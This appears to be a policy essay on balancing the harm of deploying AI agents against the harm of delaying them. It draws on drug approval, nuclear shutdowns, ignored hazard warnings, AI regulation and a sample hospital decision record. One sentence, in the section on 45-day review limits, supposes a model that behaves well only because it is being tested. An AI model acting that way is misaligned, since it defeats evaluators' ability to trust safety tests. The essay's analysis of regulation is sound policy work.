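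The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab had a third kind of outcome, in which patients took the risk of early access but the trial meant to confirm its benefit never settled whether it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021, after patient groups had campaigned for it. It was the first new drug for the disease since 2003. It removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, but experts disagreed about whether it slowed the disease. In 2024 its manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug and stopped the trial.

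These three cases show that the value of accelerated approval depends on finishing the second trial quickly and acting on the result, though they can't show how often accelerated approval succeeds. The results of Makena's trial took eight years to arrive, and the FDA took more than three years after that to withdraw the drug.

### The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods

Bayesian methods start with a probability based on earlier evidence, called the prior, and update it with the trial's results. This gives an estimate of how likely the drug is to work, which is what most patients would want to know. The usual 2.5 per cent is the chance that a useless drug passes. As the figures above show, that can be very different from the chance that an approved drug is useless.

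In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on these methods, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It describes three ways to define success in a trial:

- keep the usual limit on how often useless drugs pass;
- require a high enough probability, after the trial, that the benefit exceeds a stated minimum;
- choose the rule that minimises expected loss, counting both the approval of ineffective drugs and the rejection of effective ones.

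The third is the method used in the threshold studies, and the guidance allows it to take account of how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. But the guidance is a non-binding draft. In it, the FDA recommends no looser threshold for any particular disease and asks companies to agree on their approach with the agency in advance.

The FDA no longer insists on the usual error limit when a trial draws on substantial earlier evidence, which Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call "a major break from the past" in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*. They support the change but warn that a company could slip in optimistic assumptions by choosing a favourable prior. They propose that the company state its prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. The guidance also allows a sceptical prior, for instance when several similar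 drugs have failed. A hospital could use a sceptical prior for a prescription agent if similar agents had performed well in tests but badly in use.

### What carries over to agents

The most useful lesson is that the evidence required should depend on how badly people need the product. Suppose deploying an agent that reads scans would harm 30 more patients a year if the agent were bad. At a clinic where scans wait weeks for a specialist, refusing a good agent would leave 90 more patients harmed each year. The clinic should deploy the agent if the chance that it is good is above 30 ÷ (30 + 90), or 25 per cent. At a well-staffed hospital, where a good agent would spare only 10 patients a year, that chance would have to be above 75 per cent. A regulator could reasonably allow the agent at the clinic but not yet at the hospital.

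This gives vendors a reason to exaggerate the need, so the clinic's baseline has to come from its own records. It also means people with the worst care receive the least-tested products, which is defensible only if the alternative is worse and someone checks whether the agent helps them.

Regulators could base that check on accelerated approval. They could permit an agent for a fixed period, name the study that must confirm its benefit, and let the permission lapse if the results are missing or poor. Makena stayed on sale partly because the FDA had to go through a long dispute to remove it. With automatic expiry, a delay would instead keep the company's agent off the market. An agent's confirmatory study can be much faster than a drug's because the agent can record every case it handles, although some harms still take years to appear.

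### What does not carry over

A drug's formula stays the same after approval, while an agent may get a new underlying model every few months. The FDA's guidance on earlier trials offers a partial solution, because it lets a company borrow old evidence to the extent that it is still relevant. After a small update, a hospital might count 10,000 cases without harm from the old version as 2,000 for the new one. By the rule of three, it could then be confident that the rate of harm was below 0.15 per cent, rather than the 0.03 per cent that the full 10,000 would support. If the underlying model changed, the hospital might count none of the old cases.

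The threshold studies also multiply the harm to one patient by the number of patients, which assumes that each patient reacts to the drug independently. That is roughly right for most side effects, which appear one by one, so doctors have time to notice a pattern. But a faulty update to an AI agent can reach every user overnight. If an update harms three patients at each hospital before anyone notices, releasing it to 100 hospitals at once would harm 300 patients, while releasing it to five first would limit the harm to 15. The speed of release therefore matters as much as the threshold for approval, though drug regulators rarely have to control it so closely.

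Finally, the person who takes a drug usually bears most of its risk, so it makes sense to ask heart-failure patients what threshold they want. Thalidomide was an exception because it injured children before they were born. AI agents much more often endanger people who didn't choose to use them, such as pedestrians in the path of delivery robots. A regulator has to count those pedestrians' injuries among the harms of a mistaken deployment, even if the robots' owners are willing to take the risk.

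## What nuclear shutdowns and ignored warnings show about precaution

Drug regulators usually decide about one product at a time, but governments have also had to decide whether to stop whole technologies. Some of those decisions are old enough for researchers to estimate how many people died as a result. People who think precaution does more harm than good often cite the nuclear plants that closed after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, while those who want more precaution cite asbestos and leaded petrol.

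### Japan after Fukushima

Japan got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power before the accident, and within 14 months every reactor had stopped. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, traced the effects in the country's 21 largest cities:

1. Power companies burned more imported fuel. The share of electricity from fossil fuels rose from 62 to 88 per cent.
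2. Prices went up, by as much as 38 per cent in the Tokyo region between January 2011 and December 2014.
3. Households used less electricity. A price rise of 10 per cent reduced consumption by about 3 per cent, with a lag of two months because people learn the price from their bills.
4. More people died in freezing weather, since most Japanese homes depend on electricity for heating.

The study attributes 1,280 deaths in those cities from 2011 to 2014 to higher prices.

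To show that prices caused the deaths, the researchers compared regions. Nuclear power had supplied 44 per cent of electricity in Hokkaido and Kansai but only 3 per cent in Chugoku, and prices generally rose more where dependence had been greater. The government approved price changes according to the companies' costs, so the increases weren't caused by demand for heating. The researchers found that an hour below 0°C was followed by more deaths when electricity was more expensive. They found no such effect in mild weather, when heating matters less.

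The evidence has weak points. The study found no significant effect of prices on deaths at temperatures between 0 and 4°C, although those temperatures also raise death rates. It also attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown. Partly because oil was expensive, prices also rose by 15 per cent in Chugoku and by 14 per cent in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. If prices would have risen by 14 per cent everywhere anyway, the shutdown caused only about three-fifths of the increase in Tokyo and half of the increase in Kansai, and the estimated number of deaths should be reduced accordingly. However, the estimate leaves out deaths from the air pollution that the extra fuel caused, which would raise the total.

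Neidell and colleagues compare these deaths with the toll of the accident. They cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, for a total of 1,362. That is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on extending the result to the whole country. The cities have 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,500 if winters and home heating were similar elsewhere.

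Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because the shutdown could only have saved people from future accidents. If another accident would have killed 45,000 people, the shutdown would have had to lower the chance of that accident over the four years by at least 10 percentage points to offset 4,500 deaths. If future accidents would have been like Fukushima, it would have had to prevent more than three of them. The shutdown is therefore hard to defend by counting deaths unless an accident far worse than Fukushima was quite likely. Neidell and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2021 under a new title, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, and the abstract no longer compared the two tolls.

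The shutdown may also have killed people in summer. The government asked some regions to cut their electricity use by 15 per cent and encouraged households to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions with different targets and estimated that these campaigns led to about 7,710 early deaths a year, with a particularly large effect on extremely hot days. Neidell and colleagues had found no increase in deaths from higher electricity prices in hot weather. He and Tanaka reply that higher prices explain only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, and public appeals and social pressure most of the rest.

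The gap between 7,710 deaths a year and roughly 1,100 (a quarter of 4,500) shows how uncertain the total is. If He and Tanaka are right, many of the deaths resulted from how the government managed the electricity shortage. It might have prevented some of them by telling elderly people to keep their air conditioning on and asking offices to save more electricity.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what those ten closures cost. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because coal had become cheaper and the country had more than doubled its renewable capacity. They built a baseline in four steps:

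1. They trained a computer model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017, so that it could predict each power plant's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants.
2. The model estimated every plant's output for each hour from 2010 to 2017, with the reactors closed as they really were.
3. The researchers ran it again as if the closed reactors were still working at 80 per cent of their capacity, which left less demand for the other plants to meet.
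4. They took the difference as the effect of the closures and converted it into fuel costs, pollution and deaths.

Coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their figure of 1,100 excess deaths a year.

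When Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) published the study in a journal, they replaced the $12 billion estimate with a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Exchange rates explain little of the fall, since $12 billion was worth about €10.6 billion in 2017. The rest comes from revisions to the estimate. Much of the uncertainty probably comes from the value placed on each death, because deaths make up most of the cost. The 2019 figures imply at least $7.6 million per death, and halving that value would reduce the total by about a third.

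The baseline has limits too. The model predicted plants' yearly output well, explaining 93 per cent of the variation in records not used to build it, but it couldn't produce ordinary margins of error. The main estimate also assumes that the closures changed nothing except the output of other plants. Germany raised its renewable energy targets in response to the phase-out, so without the closures it might have built fewer wind and solar farms and burned more coal. In that case, the closures cost less than the main estimate suggests. In a separate test of this possibility, the researchers assumed that renewable output would have been 30 terawatt-hours lower by 2017 without the closures.

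The cost estimate doesn't subtract the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste, though the researchers compare the two and find the benefit far smaller. A rough calculation of deaths supports them. The world has had two nuclear accidents of the highest severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten reactors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, so each accident would have to kill 1.1 million people to match 1,100 deaths a year from pollution. Most estimates of Chernobyl's death toll range from thousands to tens of thousands. The calculation leaves out abandoned land and the distress of people who have to move, but those harms would have to be enormous to reverse the result. However, nobody can identify which people died from the additional coal smoke, and 81 per cent of German residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey.

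### Warnings that governments ignored

The cases of too little precaution are at least as serious. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) and its 2001 predecessor describe hazards that governments and companies left unaddressed for decades after someone had warned of them.

| Hazard | Early warning | Action | Scale of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, from a British factory inspector | Britain completed its ban in 1999 | Hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer |
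| Leaded petrol | 1925, from experts at an American hearing | Countries began phasing it out in the 1970s | About 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the US and Europe at the peak |
| Mercury in Minamata Bay, Japan | 1956, when doctors identified the disease | The factory stopped the process in 1968 | 2,273 officially recognised patients by 2011 |

The asbestos toll comes from edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after a person inhales the fibres, so people were still dying long after the bans.

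Leaded petrol is probably the clearest mistake, because refusing it would have sacrificed little. In 1925 an alcohol additive worked equally well, and experts judged it cleaner. The industry chose lead, and for several decades it paid for nearly all the research on whether lead was harmful. Industry scientists described the amount of lead in people's bodies as normal, but in the 1960s and 1970s independent researchers showed that it was hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Children's blood lead fell quickly once countries phased out leaded petrol, but the lead in soil is still there.

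The chemical company Chisso knew it was releasing methylmercury into Minamata Bay and obstructed research into the resulting disease. The government put industrial growth first and did not stop people from eating the fish. Because doctors believed methylmercury couldn't pass from a pregnant woman to her child, they at first missed the damage to children exposed before birth, and a regulator that waited for doctors to agree would have acted too late.

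### How many alarms were false?

All the case studies in the 2001 volume were of ignored warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but found none suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

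They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Four cases passed:

- the American warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, introduced in 1977;
- the FDA's reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food;
- the mass vaccination of Americans against swine flu in 1976;
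- a 1971 decision to plant more corn in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only part of the danger, or the precaution had reduced one risk while creating another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

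Much of this result comes from the review's definition of a false alarm, which excludes any precaution against a real danger, even one that kills more people than it saves. The review puts nuclear power among the cases where critics defined the risk too narrowly, because plants also create radioactive waste and cost a great deal to build. Japan's shutdown wouldn't count as a false alarm either, however many people died of cold, because reactors can melt down. The review therefore provides little evidence of how often regulators make mistaken refusals, since whether a refusal is mistaken depends on the balance of harms and not on whether the danger exists.

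The standard of proof also favours precaution, because scientists rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Once a regulator bans a product, there is less reason to pay for studies that might clear it. If the comparison covers only real risks and false alarms, the share of false alarms rises from 5 per cent (4 of 88) to about 12 per cent (4 of roughly 33).

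Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that many of the risks the original analysis counts as real have not been demonstrated. He objects that it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Acid rain is easier to check. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, but Hansen and Tickner count it as a real risk because a government assessment found damage to certain sensitive high-altitude forests. The same assessment found that most forests were not known to be affected. The danger was real, but that doesn't show whether the response was proportionate.

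### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a disputed case of harmful delay. Scientists genetically modified rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, and announced the first version in 2000. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

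"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" models approval as a choice that a government can postpone while it learns more. It calculates that India's government must have perceived the rice's costs as at least $199 million a year to justify waiting, and treats this figure as a measure of the opponents' influence.

The calculation assumes that farmers could have grown the rice if governments had approved it. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover dispute this in *Disembedding Grain* (2017). They argue that versions bred for the Philippines had performed poorly in field trials, so the rice was not ready and activists were not the main cause of the delay. They add that the Philippines had greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means, which lowers the benefit of the rice there. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, has blamed strict rules on genetically modified crops for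 slowing the research itself.

The dispute is about how much of the delay the refusal caused. If breeders needed until 2014 to produce a variety worth planting, approval in 2002 would have saved few people before then. If the rules accounted for half of those 12 years, opponents are responsible for six years of lost benefit. The same question arises when a vendor blames a regulator for a year's delay during which its agent was still failing tests. Opponents played a larger role in what happened later. The Philippines approved the rice for planting in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024 after opponents sued.

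### How each side chooses its cases

Neither collection of cases can show how often precaution goes wrong, because people picked the cases for how they turned out. The European Environment Agency's editors chose their topics with an advisory board, members of the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. Such specialists know the disasters in their field best. By the agency's count, five of its 34 case studies described precautionary action, including the European ban on hormones in cattle feed. Most of the 88 alleged false alarms in the other collection came from a few books and articles. Hansen and Tickner say that some companies deliberately spread claims of over-regulation to protect their products.

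Suppose regulators have dealt with 1,000 warnings. They wrongly ignored 20, acted needlessly on 20, and got the other 960 right. Someone who read two accurate books, one about the ignored warnings and one about the needless actions, would think that regulators were almost always wrong.

A better method is to draw cases at random from a list of risks. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues did this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005) to test the common belief that Europe is more cautious than the United States. They listed almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and scored which side had regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards stricter European rules after about 1990, but for most risks the balance didn't change. Famous disputes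 over beef hormones and genetically modified crops had misleadingly suggested that Europe was more cautious overall.

The study measured which side was stricter but didn't test which was right. Researchers could adapt it by drawing a random sample of the warnings that scientists raised in, say, 1990 and checking how each turned out, which would give both error rates from the same set of cases. A regulator could do the same for AI agents if it kept a register of every application it approved, delayed or refused.

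### When precaution was costly and when it was wise

The nuclear closures did harm mainly because of what replaced the reactors. Germany turned to coal, and many people in Japan went without heating or cooling. Leaded petrol had a cleaner substitute, so precaution would have done little harm. Where the substitute is worse than the product, a regulator can sometimes make the product safer instead. In the 1970s, American officials learned that nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism, can form chemicals that cause cancer. No other preservative worked as well, so the officials lowered the permitted amount and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level without weakening the protection against botulism. The alternative to the hospital's prescription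 agent is a team that already harms 60 patients a year, so having a pharmacist check the riskiest orders may be a better precaution than not deploying the agent.

The case for acting early is stronger when harm appears slowly. If a disease takes 30 years to develop, the first 20 years of use will look safe, and by the time people start dying, another 30 years of deaths may be unavoidable. For the same reason, a one-year pilot can miss a gradual loss of skill among pharmacists. Early signs can help. For example, measurements of lead in children's blood could have provided a warning well before anyone proved lasting damage.

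It matters whether a precaution can be reversed, as well as whether the product can. Nobody can remove the lead from the world's soil, but a hospital can switch off an AI agent in minutes if its staff can still do the work. Japan kept many of its reactors and restarted the first in August 2015, but Germany's closures were permanent. In 1976, one adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee never openly discussed the idea, and some officials thought it would take too long to distribute the vaccine once those signs appeared. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died as a result. Storing the vaccine would have been risky if the virus spread quickly, but it would have let the government decide later whether to use it.

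## Making organisations and regulators answer for both errors

The officials who ordered the swine flu vaccine in 1976 had reason to fear blame if an epidemic came and they had no vaccine to offer. People deciding whether to deploy an AI agent usually face the opposite pressure, because the public can see the patients an agent harms but not the ones it would have kept from harm if it had been deployed.

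### How blame shifts the threshold

At the clinic where scans wait weeks for a specialist, deploying a bad agent would harm 30 more patients a year, and refusing a good one would harm 90 more. The clinic should therefore deploy its agent if the chance that it is good is above 25 per cent (30 ÷ 120). Suppose the manager who decides expects only a tenth as much blame for a patient harmed by a refusal as for one harmed by the agent. The 90 patients then count as 9 in the manager's decision, and the manager will deploy the agent only if the chance that it is good is above 77 per cent (30 ÷ 39).

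The vendor's product team has the reverse problem. It earns its bonuses from sales, and if the clinic takes most of the blame for injuries, the team may feel only a tenth of that harm. It will want to go ahead at any probability above 3 per cent (3 ÷ 93). Even if both sides are honest, they will disagree at every probability between 3 and 77 per cent, and more data on the agent may not resolve the disagreement.

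In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's power rests on its reputation for protecting the public, which it must maintain with Congress, doctors, patients and the press. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation with all of them, and the agency can't reverse the approval without drawing attention to its mistake.

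This doesn't always make regulators cautious. In a 2002 study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. AIDS activists who protested at the agency's headquarters in 1988 made delay embarrassing too, and faster routes to approval followed. But patients who would benefit from a prescription agent have no such group. The agent's most vocal advocate is its vendor, which a regulator has good reason to distrust.

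Staff who slow a product down may also be punished for it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, one of whom alleged that the company did so because they had put safety ahead of its short-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). This is one side's account, but if employees believe it, they will be less willing to report a fault just before a launch.

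### Who has to justify a refusal

Current rules mostly require people who deploy AI to justify doing so, but an organisation that decides not to deploy an agent rarely has to explain why.

American federal agencies are under the most pressure to adopt AI. A memorandum from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), tells them to "lean forward on adopting effective, mission-enabling AI". It gave the larger agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to adoption. But it doesn't require officials to give reasons for rejecting a particular agent.

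The paperwork requirements begin when an agency deploys AI. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. The agency must then apply minimum safeguards, and if it can't reduce the risk properly, it "must cease the use of the AI".

Under the memorandum, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after finding in writing that following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer has to support this finding with a risk assessment, which makes it better documented than most arguments about the risks of not deploying AI. However, the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An official whose job is to promote AI is badly placed to judge whether a safeguard is too burdensome.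 The memorandum calls for an independent review of high-impact uses before anyone accepts the risk, and waivers would benefit from the same review.

The government's personnel office applied the memorandum to recruitment in August 2026. Its director, Kupor (2026), warns in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that agencies may be losing efficiency and quality "by failing to adopt" AI. He cites a target of 80 days for the average hire but doesn't estimate how many days AI would save or how many bad appointments it would prevent. An agency has to document why it thinks a screening tool falls outside the high-impact category, but it doesn't have to document a decision to keep reading every application by hand.

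The guidance is stricter about human review than its opening suggests. Kupor says a use still counts as high-impact if officials merely ratify what the AI produces. He also reminds agencies that the high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption", which is useful where cautious managers treat required safeguards as a reason to say no.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system's remaining risks are acceptable before selling it, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act does not require a hospital to explain why it declined a system. If an authority restricts a system, EU product law requires it to state its exact grounds, but not the benefit lost. The Act accounts for the harm of waiting in one clause, which lets an authority allow a high-risk system into use for a limited time before its assessment is complete,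 for reasons that include "the protection of life and health of persons". Amendments in 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028 but did not change the rules on refusals.

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, comes closest to treating both errors alike. It recommends that organisations document a system's potential benefits as well as the costs of its errors, consider alternatives that don't use AI, and determine "whether its development or deployment should proceed". An organisation that follows these steps will have a written basis for rejecting a system. But the framework is voluntary, and it applies only once someone has proposed a system.

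Singapore's digital regulator published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework, which is also voluntary, advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents, limit what an agent can access, and "make humans meaningfully accountable" for what it does. This advice is sound for deployment, but it makes nobody accountable for the errors that continue when an organisation decides against using an agent.

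### What three American bills would require

The US government already delays some AI models without a formal procedure. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI began the launch of GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad launch in July 2026. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), from five senators, asked for public standards. It argued that clear rules would preserve the incentive to build and use American models while letting the government act quickly on real dangers. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether a delay like the one for GPT-5.6 prevented any harm.

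Three proposals before Congress would replace this practice with law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who tests the model | What the developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
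| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Compliance with government safety standards, including for internal use |

The three bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so an overworked office could block it by not answering. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government has to step in to stop a release, so an overworked office might let a dangerous model through. The dispute between supporters and critics of the strong precautionary principle over the burden of proof is therefore partly about who has to act first.

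The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would correct some of the product team's bias, since the company would pay for more of the harm it causes. The bill's sponsors promise due process and emergency powers for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem.

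None of the published descriptions of these bills mentions a duty to estimate the benefits people might lose when a model is delayed. Two added clauses could require the regulator to publish a range for the monthly benefit lost whenever it blocks or holds a model, and a range for the expected harm whenever it permits one. The estimate of lost benefit would seldom change the decision about a model that might cause a catastrophe, but it would show people what they were giving up for the precaution.

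The bills also wouldn't reach most of the agents a hospital buys. The July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. A vendor that builds a prescription agent on someone else's model would not be a frontier developer under that definition.

### Deadlines for decisions

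A deadline is the most direct way to stop a regulator from blocking applications by delaying them. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to finish most reviews on time. The target is 6 months for urgent drugs and 10 months for the rest, down from 12 at first. When the deadline arrives, the agency has to respond, but it can still reject the drug.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drug approvals clustered in the weeks before a review deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed the data and reported no significant difference in their own analysis. Carpenter's team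 corrected its data and defended its conclusion. A fuller 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals and severe warnings.

Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster approval under the 1992 law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew. Both findings can be true, since Philipson compared the whole system with the slower one before it, while Carpenter compared drugs within the new system. Faster approval can save lives overall even if a last-minute rush causes some deaths that a better design would have prevented.

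The fees also paid for more reviewers, and earlier work by Carpenter suggests that the extra staff explain much of the gain in speed. A regulator of AI agents that is given a deadline without the staff to meet it may therefore make rushed decisions and gain little speed. It should be able to extend a review once, with published reasons, and it should compare how decisions made near the deadline turn out with how other decisions do. Automatic approval when time runs out is a poor default because it rewards vendors for submitting more material than reviewers can read in time.

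### Expiry dates and published reasons

If a refusal has an expiry date, someone has to review it. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reported on a federal draft bill with a 45-day limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

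Whether 45 days is enough depends on what the authority has to find out. In that time, the hospital group could run its agent on about 12,300 abnormal test results without letting it act. If the agent made no dangerous new errors, the group could be confident that the rate of such errors was below 0.024 per cent, just under the 0.03 per cent it needs. But 45 days without an incident are almost no evidence against a rare system-wide failure, or against a model that behaves well because it is being tested. For those dangers, the order should last until the developer meets a stated condition, and the authority should have to say on a fixed date whether that condition still makes sense.

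A refusal needs more than a vague promise of review. EU food law calls for a review of provisional bans "within a reasonable period of time". In 2003 the EU provisionally banned five growth hormones in cattle, and the ban is still in force. The ban may be justified, but nothing has obliged the EU to settle whether it is.

The authority should also publish its reasons, so that people don't have to rely on the seller's account. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Lurie and colleagues compared 61 letters in which the FDA declined to approve a drug with what the companies told the public. The press releases included about 14 per cent of the agency's statements, and 11 companies issued no release. The FDA kept these letters confidential for decades and began publishing them in bulk only in 2025. A hospital committee can avoid this problem by sending its reasons to both the vendor and the staff who asked for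 the agent.

### Independent estimates and later reviews

Publishing an estimate of what is lost by not deploying an agent does little good if the vendor calculated it. *Bias in Published Cost Effectiveness Studies* (Bell et al., 2006) examined 494 studies of medical treatments. Industry-funded studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $20,000 per year of healthy life gained. Companies may sponsor studies mainly of their better products, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a committee reading one industry-funded study can't tell which explanation applies.

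NICE, the advisory body for England's health service, has an academic group independent of the manufacturer check the manufacturer's model before it decides on a treatment. The group often changes the model's assumptions. A regulator of AI agents could arrange the same kind of check, with vendors paying fees into a common fund so that they can't choose their assessors.

Assessors' independence also needs checking. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether AI auditors had stayed independent of the companies they audit. The bill was aimed at auditors who are too lenient, but an auditor who fears blame can be too strict, so the yearly report should also look at agents that failed their audits.

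Reviews of past decisions work best when someone other than the decision-maker carries them out. The United States separated its accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board, from its transport department in the 1970s for this reason. Reviewers of decisions to reject an agent have no accident to start from, so they would have to pick decisions at random from a register. They would then have to test each one by running the rejected agent on stored cases or by following similar organisations that adopted it.

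Small samples give only a rough estimate. If reviewers drew 20 refusals and found 4 mistaken, the true share of mistaken refusals could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. That is better than no figure, and the sample can grow each year. The reviewers should judge each decision on the evidence available at the time, because officials who are judged on outcomes will learn to avoid any choice that could turn out badly.

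Deadlines, expiry dates and reviews depend on a record of what the decision-makers believed. Without that record, a manager can claim afterwards to have expected whatever happened.

### A decision record for one agent

The record below covers the hospital group's agent for following up abnormal test results. All the figures are invented and show serious harms to patients per 100,000 results, or one year's work. Separate groups should estimate the benefit and the risk, and neither should report to the project's manager.

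| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | Refuse full deployment for now. Run the agent without letting it act from 11 January to 19 February 2027, then pilot it on a tenth of results from 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028. |
| **Who answers for it** | The medical director, for harm from the pilot and for harm from waiting |
| **Baseline** | Present practice: 40 harms, from an audit of past results. Main alternative: software that lists unanswered results, 28 harms, from its supplier and unchecked. |
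| **Estimated harm from refusing** | 30 a year against present practice, or 18 against the software, if the agent works as tested |
| **Estimated harm from deploying** | 10 a year in normal use, already subtracted above. A system-wide failure would add 300, with a yearly chance of 1 to 4 per cent, or 3 to 12 expected harms. If the tests are wrong and the agent is bad, 60 more a year than staff cause. |
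| **Quality of the evidence** | Benefit: a test on past cases, so count 30 per cent (9 a year, or about 5 against the software). Failure: engineers' judgment, with no operating record. |
| **Reason for the decision** | The benefit that the evidence supports lies within the range of expected harm from a failure. The pilot will improve the evidence and test a daily check meant to stop a failure early. |
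| **Harm from waiting** | If the agent is good, about 3 patients during the silent run and 27 during the pilot year |
| **Who gains** | Patients whose results staff would have missed, and the vendor |
| **Who bears the risk** | Patients in the pilot, who can ask for a person instead. Staff keep all results for patients whose records are split between two systems, because the agent would harm more of them. |
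| **Conditions for expanding** | No more than 4 serious harms, no new kind of harm in 10,000 checked results, and a working alarm when engineers cut the laboratory link. One new kind of harm extends the pilot to about 16,000 results. |
| **Conditions for stopping** | A fifth serious harm, or any batch of results closed without action. Staff take over the same day. |
| **Review dates** | 1 September 2027 for progress, and 31 March 2028 for a final decision |
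| **If nobody decides by then** | The agent stays off, and each month the chief executive publishes the estimated number of patients harmed by the delay, starting from 2.5 and corrected for the pilot's results. |
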